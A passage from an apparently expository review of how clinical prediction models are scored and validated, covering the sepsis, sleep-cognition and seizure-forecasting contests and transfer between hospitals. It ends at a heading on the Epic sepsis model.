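If the record covers this whole period, ideal predictions for one septic patient score 7.5 points and never raising the alarm scores −10. The 17.5-point difference equals the penalty for 350 hours of false alarms. This strongly favours raising the alarm, perhaps reasonably for a disease that kills so many. But it is a judgement about what nurses' time is worth, and Reyna and colleagues say that hospitals can substitute their own values. A hospital that deducted 0.2 points for each hour of false alarms might well have picked a different winner.

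The organisers then rescaled the total:

$$U_{\text{normalised}} = \frac{U_{\text{total}} - U_{\text{no predictions}}}{U_{\text{optimal}} - U_{\text{no predictions}}}$$

Suppose a test set has one septic patient. A model raises the alarm for that patient from six hours before onset until three hours after, which adds 5 points, and raises 100 hours of false alarms in other patients, which subtracts 5. Its total is 0. A perfect model would total 7.5 and one that never raises the alarm would total −10. Normalising sets those totals to 1 and 0, so this model scores (0 + 10)/(7.5 + 10) = 0.57. A negative normalised score means that the hospital would be better off, by these values, with the model switched off.

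Reyna and colleagues ranked the contestants by this utility score and by AUROC, then compared the two rankings using a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.79 and 0.84 at the two hospitals that had supplied training data, but 0.05 at the third, hospital C. Between hospital A, one of the two training hospitals, and hospital C, the AUROC ranking hardly changed (0.94), but the utility rankings were almost unrelated (−0.03).

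A likely explanation is that the utility score depends on each team's alarm threshold and the AUROC does not. Models could still rank patients at hospital C, but thresholds chosen elsewhere produced too many alarms or too few. Reyna and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer the utility score, since it reflected a failure that did not show in the AUROC. But the AUROC is also useful to a hospital that can adjust the threshold on its own records before using a model. A low utility score with a good AUROC suggests that the model may need only a new threshold.

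### Risk estimates that jump up and down

Two models with the same accuracy can be very different to work with if one gives a steady risk and the other swings from 10% to 70% and back. Keoliya and colleagues measured this steadiness in two ways. For their stability score, they took pairs of predictions made for one patient within ten minutes of each other, divided the change in risk by the time between them, and averaged the results. They also counted flips, where the risk crossed the alarm threshold of 50%.

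The two measures can give conflicting results. Risks of 49%, 51%, 49% and 51% hardly change but flip three times, while risks of 55%, 95% and 60% change a lot without a flip. The first pattern is more annoying for staff who hear only the alarm, and the second for staff who watch the number.

Of the six models, Qwen3-32B, an open language model used without training on the task, was the best at predicting death in hospital, with an AUROC of 0.86. It was also the least stable, with an instability score of 0.30, while no other model scored above about 0.03. The most stable model, a version of GPT-2 that first predicts the patient's next measurements, had the lowest AUROC, 0.71.

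A model that always predicts a 2% risk, whatever the patient's condition, is perfectly stable, but a good model's predictions should change sharply when a patient starts to bleed. Keoliya and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't distinguish such justified changes from noise, so it is useful mainly for choosing between models of similar accuracy.

### The formula that ignored the recording

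The entry that ranked first of 246 in the trial phase of PhysioNet's 2026 sleep contest predicted cognitive impairment without using the sleep recordings at all. Nejedly, Jurak and Plesinger, in *The Age is a Strong Baseline*, submitted the formula

$$y = \frac{\text{age}}{100}$$

and got an AUROC of 0.817. Cognitive impairment is much more common in old age, so when the AUROC compares a patient who was later diagnosed with one who was not, the older of the two is usually the right choice. More elaborate entries could have been doing much the same thing, since older people also sleep differently.

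For the official phase, the PhysioNet Challenge organisers switched to an age-conditioned AUROC, which compares only patients whose ages $a$ differ by at most two years:

$$s = \Pr\left(z_i \ge z_j \;\middle|\; x_i = 1,\ x_j = 0,\ |a_i - a_j| \le 2\right)$$

Here $z$ is the model's risk score and $x$ is 1 for a patient who was later diagnosed. The model now gets credit for ranking a diagnosed 82-year-old above people aged 80 to 84, but not above a healthy 55-year-old. Age can still help slightly within that range. As written, the formula also counts ties as wins, so a model that gave everyone the same risk would score a perfect 1. Using the organisers' code is therefore a safer way to reproduce a score than writing new code from the formula.

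The other new score is a reward for each yes-or-no prediction $y$, based on the share $p_a$ of positive patients within two years of the patient's age:

$$r = \begin{cases} \frac{1}{p_a} - 1 & \text{if } x=1,\ y=1 \\ -1 & \text{if } x=0,\ y=1 \\ -1 & \text{if } x=1,\ y=0 \\ \frac{1}{1-p_a} - 1 & \text{if } x=0,\ y=0 \end{cases}$$

If 2% of 60-year-olds are positive, finding one of them earns 49 points. If 25% of 85-year-olds are, finding one earns 3. At a prevalence of 10%, calling everyone positive or everyone negative earns nothing on average:

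$$\text{all positive: } 0.1 \times 9 + 0.9 \times (-1) = 0$$

$$\text{all negative: } 0.1 \times (-1) + 0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{9} = 0$$

The average reward at a given age equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a perfect model scores 1. Like the AUROC, this average doesn't measure what share of alarms are false. The sepsis model at the start of this section would score 0.75, although three-quarters of its alarms were false.

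The zeros also depend on using the correct prevalence. PhysioNet calculates $p_a$ from the training hospitals. If prevalence is 10% there but 15% at the hidden hospital, a model with no skill that calls everyone positive scores 0.15 × 9 − 0.85 = 0.50.

The trial phase worked as intended. Its public leaderboard let one team show, with a one-line formula, that a high score did not require the sleep recording, and the organisers had new scores ready less than two months after the phase closed. An ordinary paper could have reported an AUROC of 0.82 "from sleep recordings" for a complicated model that also used age, and readers might never have learned how much of that result came from age.

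The change came too late for the conference abstracts, which teams had to submit by 15 April with their trial-phase scores. Those scores may mostly measure age. Converting them to the new score would require rerunning the code, and even then the effect of the new score would be mixed with that of the new patients and diagnosis window.

Cha and colleagues reported both kinds of score for two of their official entries, the second of which removed much of the influence of age.

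| Score at the hidden validation hospital | First entry | Age-adjusted entry |
|---|---|---|
| Overall AUROC | 0.836 | 0.835 |
| Age-conditioned AUROC | 0.720 | 0.736 |
| AUPRC | 0.322 | 0.302 |
| Average reward | 0.146 | 0.172 |

The first entry has a better AUPRC than the second but a worse contest score. The age-conditioned scores are well above 0.5, which is fairly good evidence that the models use information besides age. By contrast, the overall AUROC of 0.835 looks barely better than the 0.817 from age alone, though the two values were measured on different patients.

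### When a difference in rank means nothing

A score needs a margin of error, and so does the difference between two scores. A common way to estimate both is the bootstrap:

1. Draw patients at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until the new set is as large as the original. Keep all of a patient's hours or seizures together.
2. Score both models on the new set and record the difference.
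3. Repeat this a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Drawing hours instead of patients would make the range far too narrow, because one patient's hours resemble each other. Scoring both models on the same draw makes the difference between them more precise when their errors are positively correlated. In the earlier example of 500 equally good entries, each score had a standard error of about 0.027. If two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference between them is $0.027 \times \sqrt{2 \times 0.1} \approx 0.012$. A gap of 0.03 would then be convincing, but a gap of 0.016, like the one between Cha and colleagues' entries, would not.

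Contest tables often leave out margins of error. Reyna and colleagues, for example, list only the final scores of the five best teams in a sepsis contest: 0.360, 0.345, 0.339, 0.337 and 0.337. The teams in fourth and fifth place have the same score to three decimals.

The seizure detection challenge tested whether the differences in its ranking were statistically significant. HySEIZa v1 had the best average rank across the 65 patients. Sz Transformer had the best average F1 but not the best average rank, because it did very well on some patients and detected nothing in others. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Dan and colleagues found no significant difference between HySEIZa and seven other programs, including Sz Transformer. It would be more accurate to call these eight programs a leading group than to rank them from one to eight.

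But programs that tie on F1 can differ widely in how often they raise false alarms. Sz Transformer raises about one a day and HySEIZa about 13, which clinic staff would notice long before they noticed a difference in F1. The margins of error also account only for chance in which patients were in the test set. All 65 came from one Danish epilepsy centre, so resampling them can't show whether the programs would rank the same elsewhere.

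## Seizure prediction: from an open contest to independent re-evaluation

Researchers who study seizure prediction have run large open contests since 2014, and the organisers of one later retrained a leading program on a much fuller record of the same patients.

### Five dogs and two people

Brinkmann, Wagenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing reproducible seizure forecasting in human and canine epilepsy*, describe a contest that ran on Kaggle from August to November 2014. It used iEEG recordings from five dogs with naturally occurring epilepsy and two people whom doctors were monitoring before surgery. Korshunova, Kindermans and colleagues (2017), in *Towards improved design and evaluation of epileptic seizure predictors*, write that canine epilepsy closely resembles the human disease and that long recordings are easier to get from dogs. Medical Xpress (2016) reported that a Mayo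 Clinic team planned to test seizure forecasting in dogs before trying it in people.

Contestants had to predict only lead seizures, which come at least four hours after the previous seizure, because warnings about later seizures in a cluster are of little use. The organisers took the hour that ended about five minutes before each lead seizure and cut it into six ten-minute preictal clips. They took the interictal clips from times at least a week away from any seizure. The week's gap separates the two classes cleanly, but it probably makes the task easier than prediction in real use, since an implanted device must also work on the days just before and after a seizure.

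Contestants received the labels for about half of the clips and submitted a probability that each of the others was preictal. During the contest, a public leaderboard showed their scores on 40% of these test clips. Scores on the remaining "private" clips determined the final ranking.

The contest drew 17,856 sets of predictions from 654 people, and the best scored an AUROC of 0.84. The organisers then sent new clips to the ten leading entrants. Their scores fell by an average of 6.54% (range 0.3% to 20.2%) but stayed well above chance. Brinkmann and colleagues concluded that the contest had generated reproducible research.

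Korshunova and colleagues, however, concluded that later studies could not use the results as a benchmark, although their group included Brinkmann and some of the contest's ninth-place finishers. The organisers had drawn the public and private clips at random from the same months, so a public clip and a private clip could come from the same hour. A team that tuned its program to the public leaderboard was therefore also tuning it to clips recorded close in time to the private ones. When Korshunova and colleagues added clips from further away in time to the test, their three models' scores fell from 0.80–0.90 to 0.76–0.81 for one dog and from 0.74–0.78 to 0.54–0.66 for another.

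The leading entrants had also adjusted their predictions in a way that no working device could. The contest pooled the predictions for all seven subjects and computed one AUROC. Suppose a model gives one dog's interictal clips 0.1 and 0.2 and its preictal clips 0.3 and 0.4, and gives another dog's interictal clips 0.6 and 0.7 and its preictal clips 0.8 and 0.9. Each dog's AUROC is 1. But the pooled AUROC is only 0.75, because the first dog's preictal clips rank below the second dog's interictal clips, leaving 12 of the 16 pairs of preictal and interictal clips in the right order.

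Stretching each dog's predictions to run from 0 to 1 raises the pooled AUROC to 1. The contest rules allowed this, but it requires the lowest and highest predictions from the whole test period, and a device in use wouldn't have future predictions. A similar adjustment raised two of Korshunova and colleagues' models from about 0.75 to 0.80 on the private clips, which matched the top three entries.

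The check on new clips also covered few seizures. Its 5,000 clips came from four dogs and no people, and only 48 were preictal. At six clips per seizure, those 48 represent eight seizures, seven of them from one dog. Korshunova and colleagues' three models scored 0.74 to 0.76 on the private clips, but 0.59, 0.79 and 0.84 on the new ones. Because individual scores changed this much, the average fall of 6.54% is weak evidence that the forecasts were stable.

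### The three hardest patients

The next contest used only human recordings, from the Melbourne trial of the NeuroVista implanted warning device. It ran from 2 September to 21 November 2016, according to the University of Melbourne's *Seizure Prediction Challenge* (2016). Human iEEG recordings usually last no more than two weeks and often capture only a few seizures, but the implants had recorded for at least six months.

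Kuhlmann, Karoly and colleagues (2018), in *Epilepsyecosystem.org*, explain that the organisers chose the three patients whose seizures the trial's own algorithm had predicted worst. On average, each had 442 days of recordings and 211 lead seizures. The details come from Reuben, Karoly and colleagues (2020), in *Ensembling crowdsourced seizure prediction algorithms using long-term human intracranial EEG*:

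| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | 22, female | 51, female | 50, female |
| Days recorded | 559 | 393 | 374 |
| Lead seizures | 231 | 186 | 216 |
| Training clips (share interictal) | 797 (69%) | 2,027 (89%) | 2,158 (88%) |
| Contest test clips (share interictal) | 205 (74%) | 994 (94%) | 689 (91%) |
| Held-out clips (share interictal) | 12,003 (91%) | 22,630 (97%) | 25,079 (96%) |

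The contest attracted 646 people in 478 teams, who submitted more than 10,000 algorithms. The best reached an AUROC of 0.81, slightly below the 0.84 reached in 2014. But the organisers had chosen these patients because their seizures were hard to predict, so the two scores don't show whether the algorithms had improved.

The organisers again drew the private clips at random from the test clips, because Korshunova and colleagues' criticism came out only after the contest had closed. But this time they had a much larger held-out set for checking the leading algorithms. About 170 of the contest's test clips are preictal, which represents roughly 29 seizures at six clips each. By the same count, the held-out clips cover about 480 seizures, compared with eight in 2014.

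On the held-out data, the best entry's AUROC fell by 6.7%, to about 0.76. This percentage understates the loss, because random guessing already scores 0.5. The entry lost between a sixth and a fifth of its advantage over chance, which is still a good result for an algorithm picked from more than 10,000. If most of that advantage had come from luck on 29 seizures, the score should have dropped much closer to 0.5 on 480 others.

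Kuhlmann and colleagues also ran the algorithms through the stored recordings in order, as if they were issuing live warnings. With warnings on for the same share of the time as in the original trial, sensitivity was on average 1.9 times as high. For example, if the trial's algorithm had predicted 30% of a patient's seizures with warnings on for a quarter of the time, the new one would predict 57% in the same warning time. Random warnings that were on for a quarter of the time would precede about 25% of seizures.

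The comparison favours the contest algorithms somewhat. The trial's algorithm had to work live, while contestants had months of labelled recordings and nearly three months of leaderboard scores to learn from. Choosing the patients with the worst results also makes some improvement likely, because part of a very bad result is usually bad luck. With about 200 lead seizures per patient, though, luck probably explains little of the near-doubling.

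No algorithm was best for everyone. Reuben and colleagues list the leading team on the held-out data for each patient:

| | Best team | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | F | 0.779 |
| Patient 2 | A | 0.826 |
| Patient 3 | H | 0.726 |
| All clips pooled | H | 0.766 |

Kuhlmann and colleagues take this as support for choosing an algorithm separately for each patient. It is suggestive, but even if all eight algorithms were equally good for everyone, the top performer would often differ between patients by chance. A better test would be to choose each patient's algorithm using one part of the recording and check whether it still performed best on the next.

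### Combining the winners

After 10,000 attempts, the organisers wanted to know whether 0.76 was the limit for these patients. Combining algorithms often helps when they make different mistakes, so Reuben and colleagues tried all $2^8 - 8 - 1 = 247$ groups of two or more from the eight leading entries. For each group, they trained a small neural network on the private contest clips to merge the members' probabilities into one. They tried six settings for each network and tested all 1,482 versions on the held-out clips.

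The best combination (teams A, F and H) scored 0.785, compared with 0.766 for the best single team. For individual patients, the gains were between 0.5% and 1.5%. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Without the correction, 58 combinations were significantly better than team A, but with 1,482 versions tested at the 5% level, chance could produce dozens of such results.

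Even the small gain is probably an overestimate. Reuben and colleagues chose the best combination by comparing scores on the held-out clips, so those clips could no longer serve as an independent test of it. They acknowledge the problem of multiple comparisons and say they were looking for an upper bound on performance, which makes trying every combination reasonable.

Many people's seizures cluster at certain hours, so the researchers multiplied each prediction by the probability of a seizure at that time of day. This raised team A's score from 0.762 to 0.797, a larger gain than the best combination of algorithms achieved over the best single team. The contestants could not have learned such patterns properly, because the Kaggle files did not show when the interictal clips had occurred relative to the preictal ones.

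Reuben and colleagues suggest that the winning entries had reached the limit of what "black-box" machine learning can do with these data. Team A's entry already combined 11 algorithms by four people, which may be why adding more helped so little. But the limit applies to ten-minute clips without full timing information. A model that follows a patient's cycles over days or weeks, or learns each of the patient's seizure types separately, might do better.

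### Retraining on the full record

Kuhlmann and colleagues put the data and the leading algorithms on a website, Epilepsyecosystem.org, where researchers could keep developing and ranking algorithms after the contest. The site also offered an independent evaluation of the top-ranked programs on the full recordings of all 15 patients in the trial. Razavi, Cook and Kuhlmann (2021) reported an early result in a conference abstract, *Crowdsourcing and Independently Evaluating Seizure Prediction Solutions Via Epilepsyecosystem.org*.

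They picked the second-placed algorithm because it was the fastest to run. On the full record of the three contest patients, its average AUROC was 0.51, hardly better than guessing. They blamed the low score on imbalanced data, since only about 2% of the full record was preictal. After they removed some of the interictal data, the average rose to 0.75.

It is unclear how much they removed, because they write only of under-sampling the interictal class "to 90%". Starting from 98 interictal clips for every 2 preictal ones, that could mean three things:

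| Possible meaning | Interictal clips left | Interictal share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Remove clips until 90% of the data are interictal | 18 | 90% |
| Remove 90% of the interictal clips | about 10 | 83% |
| Keep 90% of the interictal clips | about 88 | 98% |

The last reading would hardly change the balance, so it seems unlikely to explain such a large improvement. Either of the other readings would bring the data close to the mix in the contest's training files, which were 69–89% interictal.

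Razavi and colleagues also don't state whether they removed interictal clips only from the training data or from the test data as well. If they removed test clips at random, the expected AUROC would stay the same, so the rise of 0.24 probably came from better training. But if they removed clips selectively, for example those with poor signals, the test may have become easier. They don't explain in the abstract how they separated training from test data, or whether they chose the 90% figure after seeing test scores. If they chose it afterward, the 0.75 is closer to a validation score than to a final result.

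In the earlier held-out check, algorithms trained on the contest's mix scored around 0.76 even though about 95% of the test clips were interictal, so having mostly interictal test data was not the problem. More likely, the second-placed algorithm failed to learn because nearly all its training examples belonged to one class, a common difficulty that is fairly easy to fix.

On this reading, the 0.51 does not refute the contest result, but someone unaware of the problem who retrained the published program on the full record could have concluded that the program was worthless. The evaluation was independent of the entrants but not of the organisers, because Cook and Kuhlmann had helped to run the contest. It also covered only the contest's three patients, although it was meant to include all 15.

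### Other attempts with the same recordings

A University of Coimbra group that took no part in either contest tested one fairly simple method on four seizure datasets. Andrade, Teixeira and Pinto (2024), in *On the performance of seizure prediction machine learning methods across different databases*, trained a logistic regression for each patient on standard measures of the signal. Its AUROC was 0.54 on the Epilepsyecosystem data and 0.56 on the 2014 contest data. They had only the public part of the Melbourne data and didn't tune the method for a leaderboard, so the winning methods could still be as good as reported. But access to the data isn't enough to get near 0.8, and other researchers also need the winners' code.

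Andrade and colleagues also found that scoring short stretches of signal, as the contests did, can be misleading. Among 40 patients from the EPILEPSIAE collection, their method beat chance in 39 when they scored five-second windows but in only five when they scored alarms. They could not repeat the comparison on the contest data because the files don't show the order of the recordings. The Melbourne organisers had the full timing information, so their own test with simulated live warnings is more valuable than the leaderboard.

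Bosl, Leviton and Loddenkemper (2021), in *Prediction of Seizure Recurrence. A Note of Caution*, object to a different part of the Melbourne result, Kuhlmann and colleagues' conclusion that useful prediction was possible "in a wider range of patients than previously thought possible". Bosl and colleagues call the results promising but point out that they came from three patients. They want much larger samples because the time a seizure takes to build up may range from seconds to more than an hour from person to person.

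The criticism is fair, because the hundreds of seizures in the held-out check all came from three women with the same implant. The check is good evidence that the forecasts were stable for them, but it can't show what share of people with epilepsy would benefit, and adding more clips from the same women wouldn't change that. These were the three hardest cases, so the improvement in them offers some evidence that forecasts for other patients could also improve on the original trial's results.

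Later work on the same trial has included more of its patients. In *Using Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) recurrent neural networks to classify unprocessed EEG*, Chambers, Cook and colleagues (2024) trained a separate model for each of ten of the 15 patients, using the first 80% of the patient's seizures for training and the rest for testing. The models combined the raw signal with the time of day and other calendar information. AUROCs ranged from 0.63 to 0.89, and all were better than chance. Chambers and colleagues developed the method on three patients and did not open the other seven patients' data until the final run, so they are less likely to have tuned it to the test results.

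Their definition of the preictal period still affected the results. When they changed it from 1–16 minutes before a seizure to 1–4 minutes, one patient's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.74 and another's rose from 0.63 to 0.77. They also excluded four patients who had fewer than 15 seizures and a fifth whose recording was short, because the models needed about 30 seizures to train. The method therefore can't yet warn people who rarely have seizures, though they might value a warning just as much.

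### Newer contests and wearable devices

It is unclear whether Epilepsyecosystem.org was still evaluating programs in 2026. For work published in July 2024, the Coimbra group obtained the site's data by completing a form and accepting terms of use. Outsiders therefore had access to the data, but this doesn't show that anyone was still running new entries on the hidden recordings.

The newer contests that Dan and colleagues list are about detecting seizures already under way, which is easier than forecasting them. They include a 2020 contest that rewarded programs for using fewer electrodes, a 2023 contest on wearable EEG, and Dan and colleagues' own in 2025. In the 2025 contest, teams trained their programs on any data they liked and submitted the finished versions to the organisers, who ran them on data from 65 patients that no team had seen.

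Nearly all the programs did much worse there than their developers had reported on data they chose themselves. In 15 of the 65 patients, none of the five leading programs correctly detected any seizures. The winner's F1 of 32% was below the 44% that an earlier study had measured for a commercial program, though that study used different patients and slightly more lenient scoring. Scores fell only slightly in Melbourne, so these results suggest that testing on new patients is much harder than testing on new recordings from the same patients. But the two contests had different tasks and scores, so the size of the difference means little.

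Combining programs may be more useful for detection than it was for Melbourne's forecasts. For 91% of the false detections, fewer than a quarter of the programs agreed, so a rule that required several to agree could remove many false alarms. It would also miss some real seizures, and Dan and colleagues did not report testing one. They have kept the evaluation platform open, so others can submit a combined program and hospitals can offer more private recordings for testing.

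Wearable devices could bring far more people into forecasting studies because they require no surgery. Meisel (2020) tested forecasts from wearable sensors on one patient at a time, after training the model on the others. This is a harder test of generalisation than either Kaggle contest set, since both let teams train on the patients they would be tested on. The forecasts were better than chance in 43% of patients. Accuracy was highest when the model used all the sensors, and it generally improved with more training data.

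Karoly and colleagues report promising results on stored data from wearables, electrodes under the scalp, and patients' seizure diaries. They argue that the accuracy a forecast needs depends on what people do with it. A modestly accurate forecast may be good enough to help a clinic choose which days to record a patient's brain activity, but changing a drug dose in response to one requires much stronger evidence. Forecasts of low risk can also do harm, because a person who trusts one may go swimming shortly before a seizure.

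## Testing at hospitals and in years the developers never saw

The Melbourne seizure forecasts still worked on new recordings, but those recordings came from the same three women with the same implants. A hospital that installs someone else's sepsis model has new patients, different staff and often different equipment. A rerun on the developers' test set can match the published AUROC to three decimals, yet the model can still fail on the hospital's own wards.

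### Why a good score may not carry over

Patients may differ between hospitals, so a model from a hospital that treats many transplant patients may have learned little about injuries from car accidents. Care habits also differ, such as when doctors order a lactate test. Monitors, filters and record systems can leave patterns in the data that a model wrongly uses as signs of disease.

Even if nothing else changes, a larger share of a program's alarms are false where the outcome is rarer. *Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG* (2025) describes PhysioNet's 2025 contest, in which programs used heart recordings to choose whom to test first for Chagas disease, because blood testing is in short supply. This parasitic infection is endemic to South and Central America and, more recently, the United States. In a place where one patient in a thousand is infected, if a program flagged 80% of infected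 people and 5% of everyone else, over 98% of the blood tests would go to uninfected people.

### Unchanged, recalibrated or retrained

A hospital can test someone else's model in three ways, which answer different questions.

| Test | What the hospital changes | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the model unchanged | Nothing | The model works as delivered |
| Recalibrate it | The scale of the risks, or the alarm threshold | The model still ranks patients well |
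| Retrain it | Every fitted parameter, using local records | The method works here, whether or not the original model does |

Recalibration usually means fitting two numbers, $a$ and $b$, on local patients:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = a + b\,\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{old}}$ is the model's original risk and $p_{\text{new}}$ the corrected one. Suppose 10% of patients died where the developers trained the model and 5% die at the new hospital, but patients who die look the same in both places, as do patients who survive. Then $b = 1$, and the correction multiplies everyone's odds by the ratio of the two hospitals' odds of death:

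$$\frac{0.05/0.95}{0.10/0.90} \approx 0.47$$

A patient with an original risk of 20% has odds of 0.25. These fall to about 0.118, which is a risk of 10.6%.

If $b$ is positive, the correction keeps patients in the same order of predicted risk, so the AUROC doesn't change. Recalibration can therefore fix a model that raises too many alarms, but it can't improve how the model ranks patients.

### The 2019 sepsis competition, hospital by hospital

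Teams in the 2019 contest had training data from hospital systems A and B but not C. A was Beth Israel Deaconess, the Boston hospital that supplied MIMIC's data, and B was Emory University Hospital. The organisers never identified C. The hospital scores below are from the conference paper by Reyna and colleagues. A program that never raises the alarm scores 0. The last column is a plain average of the three hospital scores, and the contest did not use this average.

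| Team | Final score | A | B | C | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Morrill and others | 0.360 | 0.433 | 0.434 | −0.123 | 0.248 |
| 2. Du and others | 0.345 | 0.409 | 0.396 | −0.042 | 0.254 |
| 3. Zabihi and others | 0.339 | 0.422 | 0.395 | −0.146 | 0.224 |
| 4. Li and others | 0.337 | 0.420 | 0.401 | −0.156 | 0.222 |
| 5. Singh and others | 0.337 | 0.401 | 0.407 | −0.094 | 0.238 |
| Yang and others (unofficial) | 0.364 | 0.430 | 0.422 | −0.048 | 0.268 |

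All six programs scored below zero at hospital C, which means that, by the contest's scoring, the hospital would have done better using none of them.

The final scores largely hide this. A normalised score for several hospitals together is a weighted average, in which each hospital counts in proportion to the gap between a perfect program and a silent one. The winner scored almost the same at A and B, so its row gives C's weight, $w$:

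$$0.4335\,(1-w) - 0.123\,w = 0.360, \qquad w \approx 0.13$$

C therefore accounted for about 13% of the final score. If the three hospitals had counted equally, Du's team would have finished ahead of Morrill's. A contest meant to reward programs that work everywhere should probably count hospitals equally, or rank teams by their lowest score at any hospital.

These results are for programs run unchanged, with their original alarm thresholds. The programs' stable ranking by AUROC suggests that new thresholds might have helped some of them, but it can't show how well any of them still ranked patients. The ranking would be the same if every program had lost 0.1 of AUROC at C.

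Reyna and colleagues note in the journal paper that most clinical variables had similar distributions at the three hospital systems. A buyer who compared average heart rates and blood counts before installing one of these programs could easily have found nothing alarming. Those averages would not show differences in how the hospitals collected data, and outsiders can't look for such differences without hospital system C's records.

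The two papers also give different sizes for the hidden test set. The conference paper gives 22,761 patients and the journal paper 24,819, and neither explains the difference of 2,058. The conference paper's total of 63,087 patients is ten fewer than the sum of its training and hidden patients. These discrepancies are unlikely to change the overall result at C, but a reader who wanted to repeat the scoring would not know which patients to include.

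### The 2026 sleep competition

PhysioNet scheduled the 2026 contest's final scores, which use data from the hidden test hospital, I0007, for late September. The teams wrote the papers discussed here before then, so all the scores on hidden data below come from the validation hospital, I0004. They are age-conditioned AUROCs, which compare only patients of similar age.

Ehrlich and colleagues entered three models. The simplest was a logistic regression on 49 variables, such as age, the number of breathing interruptions per hour and the share of the night spent in each sleep stage. The second was a neural network that took as input the timed sequence of sleep stages and events that a program called CAISR had marked in each recording. The third used the raw signals and a network already trained on seven public sleep datasets.

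| Design | Patients from the training hospitals | Hidden hospital I0004 |
|---|---|---|
| 49 summary variables | 0.662 | 0.703 |
| Timed sleep stages and events | 0.673 | 0.562 |
| Raw signals | 0.804 | 0.612 |

The raw-signal model led by a wide margin until it was tested at a new hospital, where it lost almost two-thirds of its advantage over chance. The simple model improved there. Ehrlich and colleagues suggest that summaries of a night's sleep depend less on the recording equipment than raw signals do. That can't be the whole explanation, since the second design also used CAISR's markings instead of raw signals and did worst of all. The simple model had far fewer parameters and a strong penalty on large weights, which may have mattered more.

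Other teams' results also make it hard to say which inputs transfer best between hospitals. Kang and Wen, in *Cross-Site Generalization in PSG-Based Cognitive Impairment Screening*, found that the rates of events marked by CAISR varied more between hospitals than their other inputs, although Ehrlich's best model relied partly on such rates. Their measures of brain-wave strength at different frequencies transferred best. Some entries' scores hardly fell. *Predicting Cognitive Impairment From Polysomnography Using Combined Sleep Depth and Fragmentation Features* reports 0.661 in cross-validation and 0.636 at I0004. That team had discarded over 99% of its candidate variables before training.

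### Can developers see the fall coming?

Several teams tried to predict their score at I0004 by leaving out one training hospital at a time. Kang and Wen compared three families of models and concluded that this method was accurate only for the family based on brain-wave frequencies. Even for that family, the estimates were a little too high, with scores of 0.645 to 0.749 at the left-out hospitals and 0.627 at I0004.

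*Rank Inversion in PSG Model Selection under Leave-One-Site-Out Evaluation*, by Nagaputra, Sheng and colleagues, compared three systems, and the one that ranked first in the rehearsal came last at I0004. The table also includes two programs by Romagnoli and colleagues and a version of Ehrlich's raw-signal model that averaged three networks, each trained without one of the hospitals.

| Entry | Left-out training hospitals | Hidden hospital I0004 |
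|---|---|---|
| Nagaputra: one stage of sleep only | 0.662 | 0.563 |
| Nagaputra: mixture of four models | 0.601 | 0.647 |
| Nagaputra: 186 summary variables | 0.553 | 0.567 |
| Romagnoli: first program | 0.520 | 0.636 |
| Romagnoli: revised program | 0.626 | 0.614 |
| Ehrlich: raw signals, averaged networks | 0.634 | 0.569 |

The rehearsal scores and the scores at I0004 both average 0.60, so the rehearsal was about right on the general level. But it didn't help in choosing between these entries. The three that did best in rehearsal average 0.58 at I0004, compared with 0.62 for the other three.

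Six entries from three teams are too few to reject the method, and Nagaputra and colleagues warn against using their result to do so. They noticed the reversal only after seeing the hidden scores. Two unrelated rankings of three systems would agree only one time in six anyway.

The training hospitals were also badly suited to a rehearsal, because one of them, S0001, supplied 857 of the 1,103 recordings in the small training set. Holding out S0001 for testing left only 246 recordings for training, whereas the organisers trained the final entry on all 1,103. The rehearsal therefore mostly measured what a model could learn from very little data.

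The smallest hospital, I0002, causes the opposite problem. It had 54 recordings, and if later diagnoses were as common there as in the whole set, about four of those patients were positive. Romagnoli and colleagues' revised program raised the average score over the three left-out hospitals by 0.106, and about two-thirds of that came from I0002, where the score rose from 0.521 to 0.729. When they pooled all the patients, the improvement shrank to 0.024.

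Nagaputra and colleagues picked the mixture because it had the best score at I0004, so they do not treat that score as an independent test.

### First place, with help from the calendar

The top entry of 513 at I0004 scored 0.847. Bao and Chatterjee, in *Hierarchical Multimodal Sleep Representation Learning for Cross-Site Cognitive Impairment Prediction*, describe a network that processes a night's recording in 30-second pieces, combines them into five-minute blocks and then combines the blocks. This network alone averaged 0.727 when tested on left-out training hospitals. A small correction raised the average to 0.804 and the score at I0002 from 0.761 to 0.918.

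Nearly all of the gain came from the recording date and an estimate of whether the hospital's records ran long enough to provide six years of follow-up. Both help because, under the contest's labelling rule, recent patients with a label are disproportionately positive. Bao and Chatterjee say that the correction models how the labels arose as well as the patients' physiology, and that it should not be interpreted as a biological sign of disease.

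A good score at a hidden hospital does not prove that a model generalises, because the organisers applied the same labelling rule everywhere and a model can exploit it. Exploiting the rule may well work again at I0007, but the date would not help in a clinic. The sleep network is probably still good, since 0.727 is higher than any rehearsal score in the table above, but Bao and Chatterjee give no score at I0004 for the network without the correction.

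### Transfer between intensive-care databases

Intensive-care researchers can run this kind of test without a contest, because several open databases cover different hospitals. In *The Impact of Multi-Institution Datasets on the Generalizability of Machine Learning Prediction Models in the ICU*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2024) used 334,812 stays from MIMIC-IV, eICU, HiRID and AmsterdamUMCdb. They trained models on one database to predict death, kidney injury and sepsis, then tested them on the others.

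The models reached AUROCs of 0.84–0.87 for death and 0.75–0.82 for sepsis where they were trained, but did worse elsewhere, in some cases by as much as 0.20. Training on several databases together reduced this drop, and the combined models did about as well at a new hospital as the best model from any single database. This is useful because a developer can't know in advance which single database will transfer best. Training methods designed to improve generalisation made no noticeable difference.

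Losses of 0.20 are not typical. In the review of ICU models by Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, performance fell by an average of 0.037 in external data, although the fall exceeded 0.05 in about half of the studies. Published studies may understate these losses, since teams have less reason to write up a model that performs badly elsewhere.

Few studies compare a transferred model with the same method retrained at the new hospital. Ji and colleagues did, using their written summaries of ICU measurements. At the third hospital system, local training reached 0.89, while the transferred models reached 0.72. The patients there were evidently not hard to predict, so the lower score must mostly come from the transfer.

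### The Epic sepsis model

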